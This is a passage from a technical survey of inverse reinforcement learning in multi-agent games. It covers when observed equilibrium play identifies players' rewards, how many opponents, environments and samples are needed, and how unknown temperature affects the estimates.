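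When the condition fails, Liao and colleagues keep every θ that satisfies the equations and has a squared norm of at most M. If both players choose left half the time, this feasible set consists of θ1 = 0 and every θ2 between −√M and √M. The limits come only from the assumed M. Choosing the smallest-norm θ would give θ2 = 0, so the inferred kicker wouldn't care whether the keeper dives toward the ball.

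Even when the rank condition holds, the weights can be misleading if the features are wrong. Suppose the observer of the 60% kicker and 70% keeper had assumed instead that each player has a favourite side, regardless of what the other does. This model also has two weights, satisfies the rank condition and fits perfectly. But if the keeper always dived left, the kicker would shoot left 11% of the time under the first set of features and 60% of the time under the second. With fewer weights than equations, wrong features may fail to fit, but with as many weights as equations and full rank, a solution always exists.

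Liao and colleagues extend the method to zero-sum Markov games with a fixed number of steps. They assume that the Q-function at each step h has the form φ(s, a, b)·θ_h, with the same d weights in every state. Each state adds m + n − 2 equations for these weights, so there can be many more features than in a one-shot game. They state that the Q-function at step h is unique if and only if the combined equations have rank d.

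That rank is impossible under their assumptions. They also assume that each transition probability is a weighted sum of the same features. The probabilities of all possible next states add up to 1, so the corresponding weight vectors add up to a vector θ⁰ with φ(s, a, b)·θ⁰ = 1 for every s, a and b. Adding θ⁰ to θ_h raises every entry of the Q-function by 1, which leaves the differences between actions unchanged. Both θ_h and θ_h + θ⁰ therefore satisfy the same equations, so the rank is at most d − 1.

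If the rank is exactly d − 1, the Q-function at that step is identified up to a constant. This matters little because adding a constant to every reward at a given step doesn't affect anyone's choices. To find the reward at step h, the observer subtracts the discounted expected value at step h + 1 from the Q-function at step h. Liao and colleagues require the rank condition at every later step as well, but rank d − 1 at steps h and h + 1 is enough, because the value at step h + 1 follows from the Q-function at that step and the observed policies.

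The rank drops further if the features can represent a reward that varies with the state but not with the players' actions. The equations compare actions only within the same state, so they can't measure such differences between states. This is the same freedom to choose V as before, and linear features remove it only if they can't represent any non-constant function of the state alone.

### Separable rewards

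For general-sum games, Freihaut and Ramponi consider rewards that split into a part for each player's action:

R(s, a, b) = R_A(s, a) + R_B(s, b)

In a one-shot game, the average reward is then R_A(a) plus a number that doesn't depend on a. The inversion formula becomes

R_A(a) − R_A(a′) = λ log(μ(a)/μ(a′))

so one observed QRE identifies R_A up to a constant. For the hunters who play Stag 90% of the time, d1 and d2 must both be 1.099.

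The two are equal because, under separability, player 1's gain from choosing one action over another is the same whatever player 2 does. The current reward therefore contains no strategic interaction. This assumption excludes the original Stag/Hare game, where d1 is 1 and d2 is −2, and Freihaut and Ramponi's own four-state game. It solves the identification problem partly by ruling out the coordination games that made multiple equilibria a concern.

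Separable rewards can still describe players who affect each other's welfare. Suppose each of two neighbours can help the other but loses some reward by doing so. If both help 10% of the time at λ = 0.5, the helper loses 1.099. The benefit of being helped belongs to R_B and could be 0 or 100 without changing how either neighbour behaves, so the observer can't tell whether it is greater than 1.099. If it is, the neighbours are in a Prisoner's Dilemma and would both be better off if they always helped.

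With several states, players can interact through the transitions even if their current rewards are separable, for instance when they must choose matching actions to reach a better state. But V is then free again, so one observed QRE no longer identifies even R_A, and the observer needs data from more environments or opponents.

Whatever the true game is, some separable reward always fits. Setting V = 0 in the inversion formula shows that λ log μ(a | s) is a feasible reward for player 1, and λ log ν(b | s) for player 2. If player 1 adopts some other policy π in state s, the expected reward plus the entropy bonus is

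λ Σ_a π(a | s) [log μ(a | s) − log π(a | s)]

This is zero if π equals μ and negative otherwise, so player 1 does best by following μ in every state, whatever player 2 does. The same reasoning applies to player 2. The inferred game therefore has exactly one QRE, the observed one, even if the true game has several.

Like the reward for repeating observed actions in a pure Nash equilibrium, this reward contains no more information than the policy. A reward of this kind fits any QRE, so observing a single QRE cannot refute the hypothesis that the players' rewards don't depend on each other's actions.

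## Narrowing the set with several opponents or environments

A single observed QRE leaves two ambiguities in player 1's reward. The value function V is free, so the observer can't tell an immediate reward from the prospect of a better state, and player 1's choices reveal only the reward's average over the opponent's actions. More records of the same equilibrium resolve neither ambiguity. The observer has to see player 1 in environments where the same actions lead to different states to separate immediate from future rewards, and against opponents who behave differently to undo the averaging.

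### One agent in two environments

With a single agent, only V is free. Cao and colleagues proved that an observer can recover the reward up to a constant by watching the agent under two sufficiently different transition laws or, in some cases, two discount factors, as long as the reward stays the same. Watching for longer under one law doesn't help. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that the freedom to shape rewards with a potential remains under a single law, even with continuous states and actions.

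With γ = 0.9 and an entropy bonus at λ = 0.5, the agent at the camp walks 65% of the time under either of two rewards. The first only penalizes waiting. The second also subtracts 9 for walking to a valley that gives 1 in each later period. If the path floods, so that each attempt succeeds only half the time, the agent tries to walk 66% of the time under the first reward and 3% under the second.

In general, the inversion formula gives one expression for the reward in each environment, and the two must agree:

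λ log π₁(a | s) + V₁(s) − γ₁(P₁V₁)(s, a) = λ log π₂(a | s) + V₂(s) − γ₂(P₂V₂)(s, a)

This is a system of |S||A| linear equations in 2|S| unknown values. It can't determine all of them, because adding a constant to the reward shifts V₁ and V₂ without changing behaviour. In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) proved that the reward is identified up to a constant if and only if the matrix multiplying the unknown values has rank 2|S| − 1. Cao and colleagues' condition is equivalent but harder to check. The camp example has two states and its matrix has the required rank of 3, so the agent's behaviour on the dry and the flooded path determines its reward up to a constant.

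Some ambiguity remains no matter how many environments are used. Suppose the state includes the weather, which changes regardless of what the agent does. A bonus for sunny days then doesn't affect the agent's choices, so Rolland and colleagues conclude that no number of experts can identify the reward. This matters little for predicting behaviour, unless the agent later gains some control over the weather. Rolland and colleagues also give a condition under which a reward learned from two experts leads to an optimal policy in a third environment, even though the reward itself isn't identified.

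### A second opponent

A one-shot game has no future, so only the averaging is a problem. For hunter 1, each partner gives one equation,

q·d1 + (1 − q)·d2 = λ log(p/(1 − p))

where q is the partner's probability of Stag and p is hunter 1's. Suppose that at λ = 0.5 hunter 1 plays Stag 80.2% of the time with a partner who does so 90% of the time, and 5.7% of the time with a partner who does so 20% of the time. Then

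0.9·d1 + 0.1·d2 = 0.7

0.2·d1 + 0.8·d2 = −1.4

and the only solution is d1 = 1 and d2 = −2, as in the original Stag/Hare game. Why the two partners behave differently doesn't matter, as long as hunter 1 has the same reward and temperature with both and responds to what each partner really does.

In a game with several states, a new opponent also changes the transition probabilities that player 1 faces. Freihaut and Ramponi suggest changing the opponent instead of the environment, since a new opponent may be easier to find. Their Theorem 4.1 applies Rolland and colleagues' condition to the two induced transition laws, P^ν1 and P^ν2. If the combined matrix has rank 2|S| − 1, the observer can recover player 1's average reward up to a constant.

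The theorem also requires the average reward to be the same against both opponents, which is a lot to ask. If the opponents have two actions, b and b′, the averages differ by

[ν₁(b | s) − ν₂(b | s)]·[R(s, a, b) − R(s, a, b′)]

So wherever the two opponents behave differently, player 1's reward must not depend on what they do. The hunters' game doesn't meet this condition, because Stag gives an average reward of 3.6 with the first partner and 0.8 with the second. With three or more opponent actions, the averages could agree by coincidence, but an observer who doesn't know the rewards couldn't confirm that they do.

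The theorem does fit games where the players affect each other only through the transitions. For example, two drivers may care only about reaching their own destinations but be able to block each other's way. For other rewards, the observer could change the transition law and keep the average reward the same by holding the opponent's policy fixed. But an opponent in equilibrium would normally adapt to the new law, so somebody would have to prevent that.

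Freihaut and Ramponi also consider two different opponents when the reward is separable, R_A(s, a) + R_B(s, b). The average rewards may now differ, so R_B joins V₁ and V₂ among the unknowns. After setting R_B to zero for one opponent action in each state, there are |S|(|B| + 1) unknowns, and their appendix requires a matrix of rank |S|(|B| + 1) − 1. (The main text has an extra factor of 2, which would make the rank larger than the number of columns.)

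With two opponents, the equations can never reach even the appendix's rank, because at least one free direction always remains besides the constant. If V₁ rises by the same amount in every state and V₂ stays fixed, a change in R_B can cancel the effect on the equations in any state where the opponents differ. In a state where they don't differ, R_B drops out of the equations and is free anyway.

### How many opponents and transition laws are enough

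Liu and Lin work out the minimum for a reward with no special structure, assuming that the observer knows the discount factor. With at least two states, identifying one player's reward up to a constant takes at least two transition laws and at least

(|S||B| − 1)/(|S| − 1)

opponent policies, rounded up. They also show that these numbers are enough if the laws and policies are suitably chosen. With 10 states and five opponent actions, the observer needs two laws and six policies.

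A second transition law is needed because potential shaping leaves player 1's choices unchanged against every opponent. Under a single law, the reward therefore remains undetermined along |S| directions, however many opponents the observer sees.

New transition laws can't replace new opponents either. A bonus that depends on the state and the opponent's action, but not on player 1's action, can influence player 1 only by giving it a reason to steer the game towards states where the bonus is higher on average. Suppose hunter 1's choices affect whether deer are plentiful or scarce. When deer are plentiful, hunter 1 gets a bonus of 0.4 if the partner hunts stag and −1.6 if the partner hunts hare. When deer are scarce, the bonuses are 2 and −3.

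| Partner | Partner's probability of Stag: deer plentiful | Deer scarce | Average bonus: deer plentiful | Deer scarce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 60% | 0 | 0 |
| B | 30% | 40% | −1 | −1 |
| C | 50% | 50% | −0.6 | −0.5 |

With partner A or B, the average bonus is the same in both states, so it doesn't affect hunter 1's choices, whatever the transition law. With partner C, the bonus gives hunter 1 a small incentive to keep deer scarce.

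The formula follows from counting such bonuses. A bonus has |S||B| entries, and it stays hidden from one opponent policy only if its average under that policy is equal across states, which gives |S| − 1 equations. After E policies, at least |S||B| − E(|S| − 1) directions are still hidden, and the observer wants only the constant to remain. Because such a bonus is itself a separable reward, the same minimum number of policies applies to separable rewards. This minimum is never less than three, which also explains why two opponents weren't enough.

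In Liu and Lin's smallest example, with two states and two actions per player, one opponent policy gives two equations for eight payoffs. Three opponent policies under one transition law give six independent equations, leaving two free directions. Adding a second transition law gives a seventh, leaving only the constant free.

Assumptions about the reward can greatly reduce these numbers. Suppose a firm has five rivals, each in or out of the market, and there are 10 states. The rivals have 32 joint actions, so the observer needs 36 different policies. If each active rival changes the firm's profit by the same amount (which may vary with the state and the firm's own action), three policies are enough. A single transition law can then also be enough, though the observer needs a few more policies.

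### When the opponents are too similar

The rank conditions require only that the opponents differ, however slightly. Suppose hunter 1's two partners play Stag 50% and 51% of the time. At λ = 0.5, hunter 1 then plays Stag 26.9% of the time with one and 28.1% with the other. In principle this is enough to find d1 and d2, but if sampling error hid the difference in hunter 1's play, the observer would conclude that d1 equals d2. Estimating d1 − d2 involves dividing by the gap between the partners' probabilities, so if the gap is ten times smaller, the observer needs about a hundred times as much data for the same precision.

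Estimating the reward takes even more data when it depends on two rivals jointly. Suppose a firm loses money only when both rivals enter the market. The rivals decide independently, so the probability that both enter is the product of their two probabilities. If each probability varies by 0.1, the part of the product that their separate effects can't explain varies by only about 0.01. If each probability varied ten times less, the estimate would need about 10,000 times as much data. Liu and Lin prove that extra transition laws can't improve these rates.

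Liu and Lin then examined how much of the payoffs they could identify from real data, using American Airlines' decisions about which routes to serve in competition with Southwest. The data cover 2,204 combinations of route and quarter on 241 routes between large US cities from 2016 to 2019. They divided the routes into six groups by period and distance, and treated each group as a separate environment. With 12 states, there were 48 payoff parameters. The equations had rank 42, short of the 47 needed to identify everything except the constant.

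Even the identified payoffs were hard to measure. For the best-measured effect of Southwest on American's payoffs, the 95% confidence interval was 52.7 units wide, on a log-odds scale where American's observed behaviour spanned only 8.9. As a rough benchmark, Liu and Lin estimate that narrowing the interval to 8.9 would take about 35 times as much data. Southwest was active in 95.4% of the observations, which left little variation to learn from. They tried dividing the data in five ways, and in three of them Southwest's policy varied no more between groups than sampling noise would produce. Some of the remaining variation may reflect differences between the routes rather than in how Southwest behaves on them.

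### Choosing what the other player responds to

An observer who takes part in the game can create the variation. In *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, Bergerault and colleagues study a leader who repeatedly commits to a policy and sees how a follower with an entropy bonus responds. The leader needs to know only enough about the follower's reward to choose a good policy. They measure the leader's loss compared with the best policy it could have committed to.

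They prove (Lemma 2) that in some games a leader who learns from one fixed policy can't guarantee a small loss, however much data it collects. In the hunters' game, for example, suppose hunter 1, the leader, has the original payoffs and has always played Stag with probability 90%, and the follower has responded by playing Stag 90% of the time too. At λ = 0.5, these records fit both a follower with d1 = 1.5 and d2 = −2.51 and one with d1 = −0.5 and d2 = 15.49. Always playing Stag is hunter 1's best policy with the first follower, bringing about 3.8 a morning, but it brings only 1.1 with the second, where playing Stag 82% of the time brings 3.8.

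Bergerault and colleagues give an algorithm that begins with a warm-up in which the leader tries a range of policies. In each later round, it estimates the follower's reward and chooses the leader policy whose response should be most informative. If the reward is a weighted sum of d known features, the leader's loss after K further observations is of order d/√K, up to logarithmic factors. They also show that no algorithm can beat the 1/√K rate in general. However, the guarantee requires a warm-up that grows exponentially with the size of the rewards relative to the temperature.

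The researchers tested the active algorithm on a simulated wildlife reserve, with a ranger patrol as leader and a poacher as follower. They compared it with several other methods. Two of these chose the patrol policy at random, one anew each time and the other only once at the start. Others learned from samples of an equilibrium the researchers had computed from the true rewards. On average over 50 runs, the active algorithm roughly matched or beat all of them, even though the methods that learned from an equilibrium started with an advantage.

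### Observing agents in different groups

Villin and Dimitrakakis get their variation by having agents play in different groups. Their agents may care about one another. In a two-player game, agent 1's reward is

R₁(s, a, b) = r₁(s, a) + w₁ r₂(s, b)

where r₁ and r₂ are the agents' intrinsic rewards and w₁ is agent 1's altruism level. It is zero for an egoist and negative for someone who wants the other to do badly. The model assumes that the agents know each other's intrinsic rewards and that an agent has the same altruism level towards everyone.

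These rewards are separable, so altruism has no effect in a one-shot game. With several states, an altruist can steer the game towards states where the other agent does well. But if the observer sees only one pair of agents, the same behaviour could also arise because the agent's own reward is high in those states.

For n-player games, Villin and Dimitrakakis consider n + 1 agents and observe each in at least two groups. For example, three agents could play a two-player game in three pairs. Villin and Dimitrakakis state that if each agent's two groups meet the rank condition of 2|S| − 1, the observer can recover every altruism level exactly and every intrinsic reward up to a constant. This doesn't contradict the minimum of three opponents, because the part of agent 1's reward that depends on agent 2 is now a multiple of r₂ rather than arbitrary, and agent 2's own choices provide evidence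 about r₂.

The theorem needs an exception for the case where agents 2 and 3 have constant intrinsic rewards. The rank condition can still hold in this case, because the two agents may behave differently if one wants to help agent 1 and the other wants to harm it. But agent 1's actions can't change either agent's intrinsic reward, so agent 1's altruism level can't be inferred from its behaviour.

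In their experiments, Villin and Dimitrakakis kept the total amount of data the same and varied whether it came from one group or several. In random three-player games with 512 states, their best method had an altruism error of 0.024 with four groups and 0.352 with one, on a scale where random guessing scores 1. Its error in the intrinsic rewards was about seven times lower with four groups. A second method, which assumed the agents were playing a QRE, improved much less, with an altruism error of 0.040 with four groups and 0.059 with one. Since one group leaves the rewards ambiguous in theory, the second method's low error with one group is probably due partly to its prior assumptions about the rewards.

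They also simulated a kitchen with three slightly antisocial chefs, two of whom worked each shift. After inferring the chefs' intrinsic rewards, they replaced one chef with an AI partner and set its altruism level anywhere from strongly hostile to strongly helpful. They compared the remaining chef's results with those alongside a partner that knew the true rewards. The error was 0.025 when the method had learned from all three pairs and 0.330 when it had learned from one. With a competing method that learned from one pair, raising the AI partner's intended altruism didn't help the remaining chef and sometimes made things worse.

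### What several equilibria can reveal

Multiple equilibria can also provide the variation, without any change to the players or the game. In the matching game at λ = 0.25, both players choose the first action 97.9% of the time in one QRE and 2.1% of the time in another. An observer who sees both equilibria, perhaps in two different villages, has two equations for each player:

0.979·d1 + 0.021·d2 = 0.958

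0.021·d1 + 0.979·d2 = −0.958

Their only solution is d1 = 1 and d2 = −1, the true values. When λ is 0.5 or more, both players choose at random in the only equilibrium, and the observer learns only that d1 + d2 = 0. This would also be true if the players wanted to mismatch or didn't care. So when the temperature is high enough to make the equilibrium unique, the observer can't tell what kind of game this is. In games with several states, multiple equilibria can help with the averaging but not with V, because all the equilibria share one transition law.

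The observer has to know which records belong to which equilibrium. At λ = 0.25, the original Stag/Hare game has one QRE where each hunter plays Stag 97.6% of the time and another where they almost never do. If half the records come from each, an observer who treats them as a single equilibrium will estimate that each hunter plays Stag 48.8% of the time. The inversion formula then gives a gain from Stag over Hare of about −0.01 against a partner who plays Stag that often, but the true gain is −0.54.

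Unsorted records can still be informative. Within one equilibrium, the players randomize independently, so their actions are uncorrelated. If half the matching game's records come from each of the two outer equilibria, each player chooses the first action half the time, yet they match 96% of the time. Across equilibria, one player's probability of choosing the first action rises with the other's only if d1 is greater than d2. A positive correlation therefore shows that the players lean towards matching, even if the observer doesn't know the temperature.

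*Inference of Signs of Interaction Effects in Simultaneous Games with Incomplete Information* (de Paula and Tang, 2012) turned this idea into a statistical test and applied it to when US radio stations play commercials. *The Strategic Timing Incentives of Commercial Radio Stations* (Sweeting, 2009) had used multiple equilibria to help identify the stations' incentives, and found that stations want to play commercials at the same time as one another, especially during rush hours and in smaller markets. De Paula and Tang's results agreed. The test assumes that the players share no information that the observer lacks. Two hunters who both base their choices on weather that the observer doesn't see would also make correlated choices, even if neither cared what the other did.

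## How much data the estimates need

The inversion formulas require the players' exact policies and the exact transition probabilities. A real observer has only samples of both, so the feasible set it computes is an estimate. That estimate can leave out rewards that fit the true policies, or include rewards that don't.

### Judging an estimated set

The Hausdorff distance between the true and estimated reward sets accounts for both kinds of error. The distance between two rewards is their largest difference in any entry. The Hausdorff distance is at most ε if every reward in the true set has a match within ε in the estimated set, and every reward in the estimated set has a match within ε in the true one. Both requirements are needed because an algorithm could satisfy the first by returning every possible reward, and the second by returning only the zero reward, which fits any Nash equilibrium.

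Freihaut and Ramponi use the same two-sided form but measure the Nash gap. For every true reward, there must be an estimated reward whose equilibria all have a Nash gap of at most ε under the true one. Conversely, for every estimated reward, there must be a true reward under which the estimated reward's equilibria all have a gap of at most ε. They add the second condition to rule out returning every reward, but it doesn't do this for Nash equilibria because the true set always contains the zero reward. Every policy has a Nash gap of zero under that reward, so any estimated reward satisfies the second condition.

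The proofs bound the distance between rewards, so we can read the results as Hausdorff bounds instead. If two rewards differ by at most c in every entry, the values they give any joint policy differ by at most c/(1−γ). An equilibrium under one reward therefore has a Nash gap of at most 2c/(1−γ) under the other.

Even the exact feasible set contains rewards that can lead hunters who should hunt stag to settle on hare, so a small Hausdorff distance doesn't guarantee that a new team will avoid bad equilibria.

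### Sampling for a pure equilibrium

Freihaut and Ramponi assume a generative model, which is a simulator that returns a random next state for any state and joint action the observer asks about. In each round, their uniform sampling algorithm asks once about every combination of state and joint action and updates the estimated transition probabilities. It stops when a confidence bound on the error falls below the target. For experts in a pure Nash equilibrium, the number of samples is at most of order

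γ² R²max |S| ∏|Aᵢ| / ((1−γ)⁴ ε²)

up to logarithmic factors, where Rmax is the largest absolute reward and ∏|Aᵢ| is the number of joint actions.

Each factor comes from the error-propagation theorem, which splits the reward error into two parts. The first comes from mistakes about which actions the experts use, and it disappears once the observer has seen each player act once in every state, because the observer knows that the experts play pure strategies. The second is γ times the error in the expected value of the next state. Values can be as large as Rmax/(1−γ), and the error of an average over N samples shrinks like 1/√N, so the reward error is about γRmax/((1−γ)√N). Converting this into a Nash gap multiplies it by another factor of 1/(1−γ). Setting the result equal to ε and solving for N gives the number of samples needed for each of the |S|∏|Aᵢ| combinations of state and joint action.

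With 10 states, two players with 5 actions each, γ = 0.9, Rmax = 1 and ε = 1, the formula gives about 2 million samples, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The largest possible Nash gap here is 20. In a one-shot game, γ is zero, so the formula gives zero samples. One observed play of the game is enough to learn a pure equilibrium if the observer already knows that it is pure.

### Rare actions in a QRE

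For experts in a QRE, Freihaut and Ramponi's bound has an extra factor of 1/Δmin⁴, where Δmin is the smallest probability with which either player takes any action in any state. According to the error-propagation theorem, the error in the reward for a against b is now at most

2/(νν̂) × [λ·(error in log μ) + γ·(error in the next state's value) + Rmax·(total error in the opponent's policy)]

Here ν and ν̂ are the true and estimated probabilities of the opponent's action b, and the total error in the last term sums the errors in these probabilities over all the opponent's actions. The fraction in front can be as large as about 2/Δmin². The number of samples needed grows with the square of this fraction, so it scales as 1/Δmin⁴.

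The proof of the bound has gaps. One lemma treats 1/(νν̂) as if it shrank to zero with more data, although it is never less than 1. The next step adds this quantity to the bracket instead of multiplying the bracket by it, and puts γ in front of the errors in the policies. The final bound is therefore zero for a one-shot game, even though the observer still has to estimate how often the players take each action. If we multiply as the theorem requires and use Freihaut and Ramponi's estimate for the logarithms, the first term in the bracket leads to 1/Δmin⁶.

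Neither power is necessary. The fraction appears because Freihaut and Ramponi correct the reward against a single opponent action b, which may be rare. We can spread the correction over all of them instead. Let K(s, a) be the average reward that the inversion formula gives for the true policies, and K̂(s, a) the one it gives for the estimates with the same V. For any feasible R, define

R̂(s, a, b) = R(s, a, b) + K̂(s, a) − Σ_b′ ν̂(b′ | s) R(s, a, b′)

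This adds the same number to the reward for a against every opponent action. The average of R̂ under ν̂ is K̂, so R̂ fits the estimates. The number added is at most |K̂ − K| plus the last term in the bracket, with no division by ν. (R̂ may exceed the limit Rmax by that small amount.)

Δmin now affects the error only through log μ̂. If a player takes an action with probability p, N observations give p with a relative error of about 1/√(Np). Once the observer has seen every action a few times, reducing this part of the error to ε takes a number of observations proportional to λ²/(Δmin ε²). No method can avoid this in a one-shot game, because if two players' payoff gaps differ by ε, their probabilities of taking the rare action differ by a factor of about exp(ε/λ). For ε below λ, telling them apart takes about λ²/(Δmin ε²) observations.

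The table shows a player with two actions whose expected payoffs differ by 1. The last column gives the number of observations needed to estimate this difference with a standard error of 0.1 when λ is known.

| Temperature λ | Δmin | 1/Δmin⁴ | Observations needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.475 | 20 | 40,000 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 190 | 510 |
| 0.5 | 0.12 | 5,000 | 240 |
| 0.1 | 0.000045 | 2×10¹⁷ | roughly 22,000 |

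A smaller λ makes Δmin smaller, contrary to Freihaut and Ramponi's remark that a small λ can make it sufficiently large. Players with a low temperature almost never take the worse action, and an observer can estimate how much worse it is only from how often they take it. At λ = 0.1 and a payoff difference of 1, the worse action appears on average once in 22,000 observations. That many observations are just enough, because an error by a factor of e in the action's frequency changes the estimated payoff difference by only λ. If the action doesn't appear in the first 1,000 observations, the inversion formula gives an infinite difference, but the observer can say with 95% confidence only that the difference is at least 0.58.

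The factor 1/Δmin⁴ is part of an upper bound, and at low temperatures it greatly overstates how much data the observer needs. It is also misleading at high temperatures, where it is smallest even though the observer needs a lot of data. At λ = 10, for example, the player chooses the better action 52.5% of the time, which takes many observations to distinguish from 50%.

### Matching bounds for one-shot Nash play

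For two-player one-shot games, Barbara and colleagues found how much data an observer needs when the players are in a Nash equilibrium that may be mixed. Their method counts how often each player takes each action and returns every pair of payoff tables for which these frequencies are an equilibrium. If the players have n actions each and take every action they use with probability at least πmin, the number of observations is of order

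log(1/δ)/log(1/(1−πmin)) + (n + log(1/δ))/ε²

where δ is the permitted probability of failure. They also prove that in the worst case no method can do better, apart from logarithmic factors.

The first term is the number of samples needed to find out which actions the players use. With πmin = 1% and δ = 5%, it is about 300. The second is the number needed to estimate the frequencies, and πmin doesn't appear in it because Barbara and colleagues also correct a whole row of the payoff table at once.

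When players may fall short of their best response by α, the observer no longer needs a minimum probability. The data requirement becomes (n + log(1/δ))/(ε²α) for small ε, and Barbara and colleagues again prove a matching lower bound. With a tolerance of α = 0.01, a single observation of hare no longer changes the conclusion, but estimating the frequencies takes 100 times as much data.

Such matching bounds for the whole feasible set still seem to be missing for QRE play and for games with several states.

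### Zero-sum games with linear features

Liao and colleagues estimate the weights θ in a zero-sum game with linear features by counting how often each action is played, putting these frequencies into the linear QRE equations, and solving for θ by least squares. If the equations determine θ, the squared error summed over the payoff table is of order (m² + n²)/N for N observations of players with m and n actions, apart from a term that depends on the confidence level.

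If the equations don't fully determine θ, the method returns a confidence set instead of a single estimate. This set contains every θ within the norm limit for which the sum of squared errors in the equations is at most a threshold κ. With a suitable κ, it contains the whole feasible set with high probability, and the Hausdorff distance between the two sets shrinks like 1/√N. The constant in this rate depends on the smallest action probability, because κ contains λ² divided by roughly the square of that probability.

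Simulations covered two one-shot games at λ = 2, with 1,000 to 1,000,000 observations and 100 repetitions for each sample size. In the first game, the players had 4 and 6 actions and there were two weights to estimate. The errors in the weights and payoffs fell at about the predicted rate. In the second, each player had 6 actions and there were six weights, which the equations didn't determine. The estimated weights and payoffs therefore didn't converge to the true ones, but the quantal response equilibrium (QRE) computed from them still approached the true QRE.

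For Markov games, Liao and colleagues use records of complete runs and need no simulator. Working backwards from the last step, they estimate the Q-function from the players' choices and use regression to estimate the expected next value. The Hausdorff distance between the estimated and true reward sets again shrinks like 1/√T, where T is the number of runs. They tested this on a game with four states, six steps and five actions per player, also with λ = 2.

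| Sample size | Error in the rewards | Error in the QRE |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.46 | 0.0071 |
| 20,000 | 1.90 | 0.0051 |
| 50,000 | 1.56 | 0.0033 |
| 100,000 | 1.44 | 0.0024 |

A 1/√T rate would reduce an error by 29% each time the sample size doubles. Between the last two rows, the error in the QRE fell by 27%, but the error in the rewards fell by only 8% and seems to be levelling off well above zero. This is probably because, under Liao and colleagues' assumptions, the equations can't determine a constant in the Q-function at each step, however much data there is. They conclude that the method is statistically consistent, but their theorem concerns the distance between two sets and doesn't guarantee that a reward picked from the estimated set will approach the true one.

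### Records without a simulator

The guarantee for Markov games requires every state to have at least a fixed probability C of occurring at each step. A game that always starts in the same state violates this condition at the first step. The number of runs must also be large compared with 1/(CΔmin²). For players with two actions and Δmin = 0.000045, the guarantee requires more than 15 billion runs. *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, which also estimates the temperature, makes a similar assumption about states and assumes the true transition probabilities are known when it recovers rewards.

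Liao and colleagues also offer a version without the minimum C, in which the players' policies depend on a few parameters shared across states. It bounds the average error over the states that the experts visit. As with copied policies, a small average error doesn't guarantee a small Nash gap, because a player may deviate into a rarely visited state.

For general-sum games, Freihaut and Ramponi leave learning from fixed records open. They point out that experts in a QRE automatically cover the game because they take every action with positive probability. At low temperatures, this coverage may not help much. If reaching a state takes three actions in a row that each have probability 0.000045, the experts get there about once in 10¹³ attempts.

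*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) studies a related problem: a single-agent task with several imperfect demonstrators, each with a stated level of suboptimality. Each demonstrator adds a linear constraint, and one of the paper's guarantees requires only that the demonstrators together cover enough of the task, even if none is close to optimal.

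With several agents, the available results are about imitating policies. *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data* (2025) proves that no method limited to a fixed dataset can learn an equilibrium in general when a coefficient measuring the data's coverage is infinite. *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation* (2026) overcomes poor coverage in games with linear features by letting the learner interact with the experts, and the amount of data required doesn't grow with the number of states.

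### More players

The number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of players. Ten players with 5 actions each have 9,765,625 joint actions in every state, and uniform sampling requires samples of all of them. Freihaut and Ramponi defend this by noting that equilibrium computation in ordinary learning in games also has exponential worst-case bounds. *Provable Memory Efficient Self-Play Algorithm for Model-free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites a learning algorithm whose data needs also grow with the number of joint actions and calls this the "curse of multiagent".

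But if the equilibrium is pure, estimating the feasible set requires sampling only the observed joint action and single-player deviations from it. For the ten players, that is 41 joint actions per state. Freihaut and Ramponi's formula wrongly constrains the rewards at all other joint actions too, so it seems to require the transition probabilities for every joint action.

For a QRE, the observer needs to know what happens after each of a player's actions when the others play as usual. The observer can query the simulator for each action, drawing the others' actions from the records. With ten players, this gives 50 cases per state, one for each action of each player. The number of cases again grows exponentially with the number of players when a new team wants to compute an equilibrium, because the team may have to consider joint actions that the experts would almost never play.

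Writing down a full reward table is also impractical with this many players. *Suboptimality Loss for Inverse Learning from Imperfect Equilibria* (2026) avoids the table by assuming that one parameter vector generates every player's payoffs through known features. The number of unknowns then needn't grow with the number of players. However, the method looks for a single vector that explains the data well and doesn't estimate the whole feasible set.

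## What is assumed about temperature and noise

The inversion formula multiplies the logarithms of action frequencies by λ to get payoff differences. But an observer rarely knows λ, and the use of the logarithm depends on a particular assumption about why players randomize.

### Rewards and temperature scale together

Multiplying a player's rewards and temperature by the same factor leaves the player's behaviour unchanged. This holds in both one-shot and Markov games, because the soft values grow by that factor too. Observers therefore can't tell a player with small rewards and a low temperature from one with proportionally larger rewards and a higher temperature. If a hunter plays Stag 90% of the time, Stag's average gain over Hare would be 0.22 if λ = 0.1, 1.1 if λ = 0.5 and 11 if λ = 5.

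Not knowing λ adds one free direction to each player's feasible set. With 10 states and two players who have 5 actions each, the set has 210 dimensions when λ is known and is half of a 211-dimensional subspace when λ is unknown. The larger set is a cone, so the scale of the rewards is unknown, just as it is after Nash play. A bound on the rewards gives only an upper bound on λ. If all rewards lie between −2 and 2, the average gain from Stag is at most 4, so λ could be any positive value up to 1.82.

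The scale of the rewards doesn't affect the Nash equilibria of the inferred game. A new team with the demonstrators' temperature would also have the same QREs whichever pair of rewards and temperature the observer picks. But the scale matters when the observer compares a reward with something else, such as a cost in money or another player's reward.

If players can have different temperatures, each player's rewards have their own unknown scale. Suppose moving camp would help hunter 1 and harm hunter 2. An observer who assumes equal temperatures infers a gain of 2 and a loss of 1, and recommends the move. But if hunter 2's temperature is three times as high as hunter 1's, the loss is 3, and the move would lower the hunters' total reward.

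An observer who can change a reward by a known amount can measure the temperature λ. Suppose somebody pays hunter 1 an extra 0.5 for each morning spent hunting stag, and the partner's policy stays the same. The log-odds of Stag then rise by 0.5/λ. A hunter who played Stag 90% of the time would now play it 96% of the time at λ = 0.5, but only 91% at λ = 5. The method fails if the payment changes the temperature, for instance because the hunter is more careful when there is more to gain.

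### Fixing the size of the rewards

*Blind Inverse Game Theory* tries to recover both the rewards and the temperature λ in zero-sum games whose rewards are linear in features, with d weights θ. It assumes that both players have the same temperature and that the observer knows the norm of θ, usually taken to be 1. The method first solves the linear QRE equations by least squares as if λ were 1, which gives an estimate of θ/λ. If θ has norm 1, the norm of this estimate should be 1/λ, which gives λ. Multiplying the estimate by λ then gives θ.

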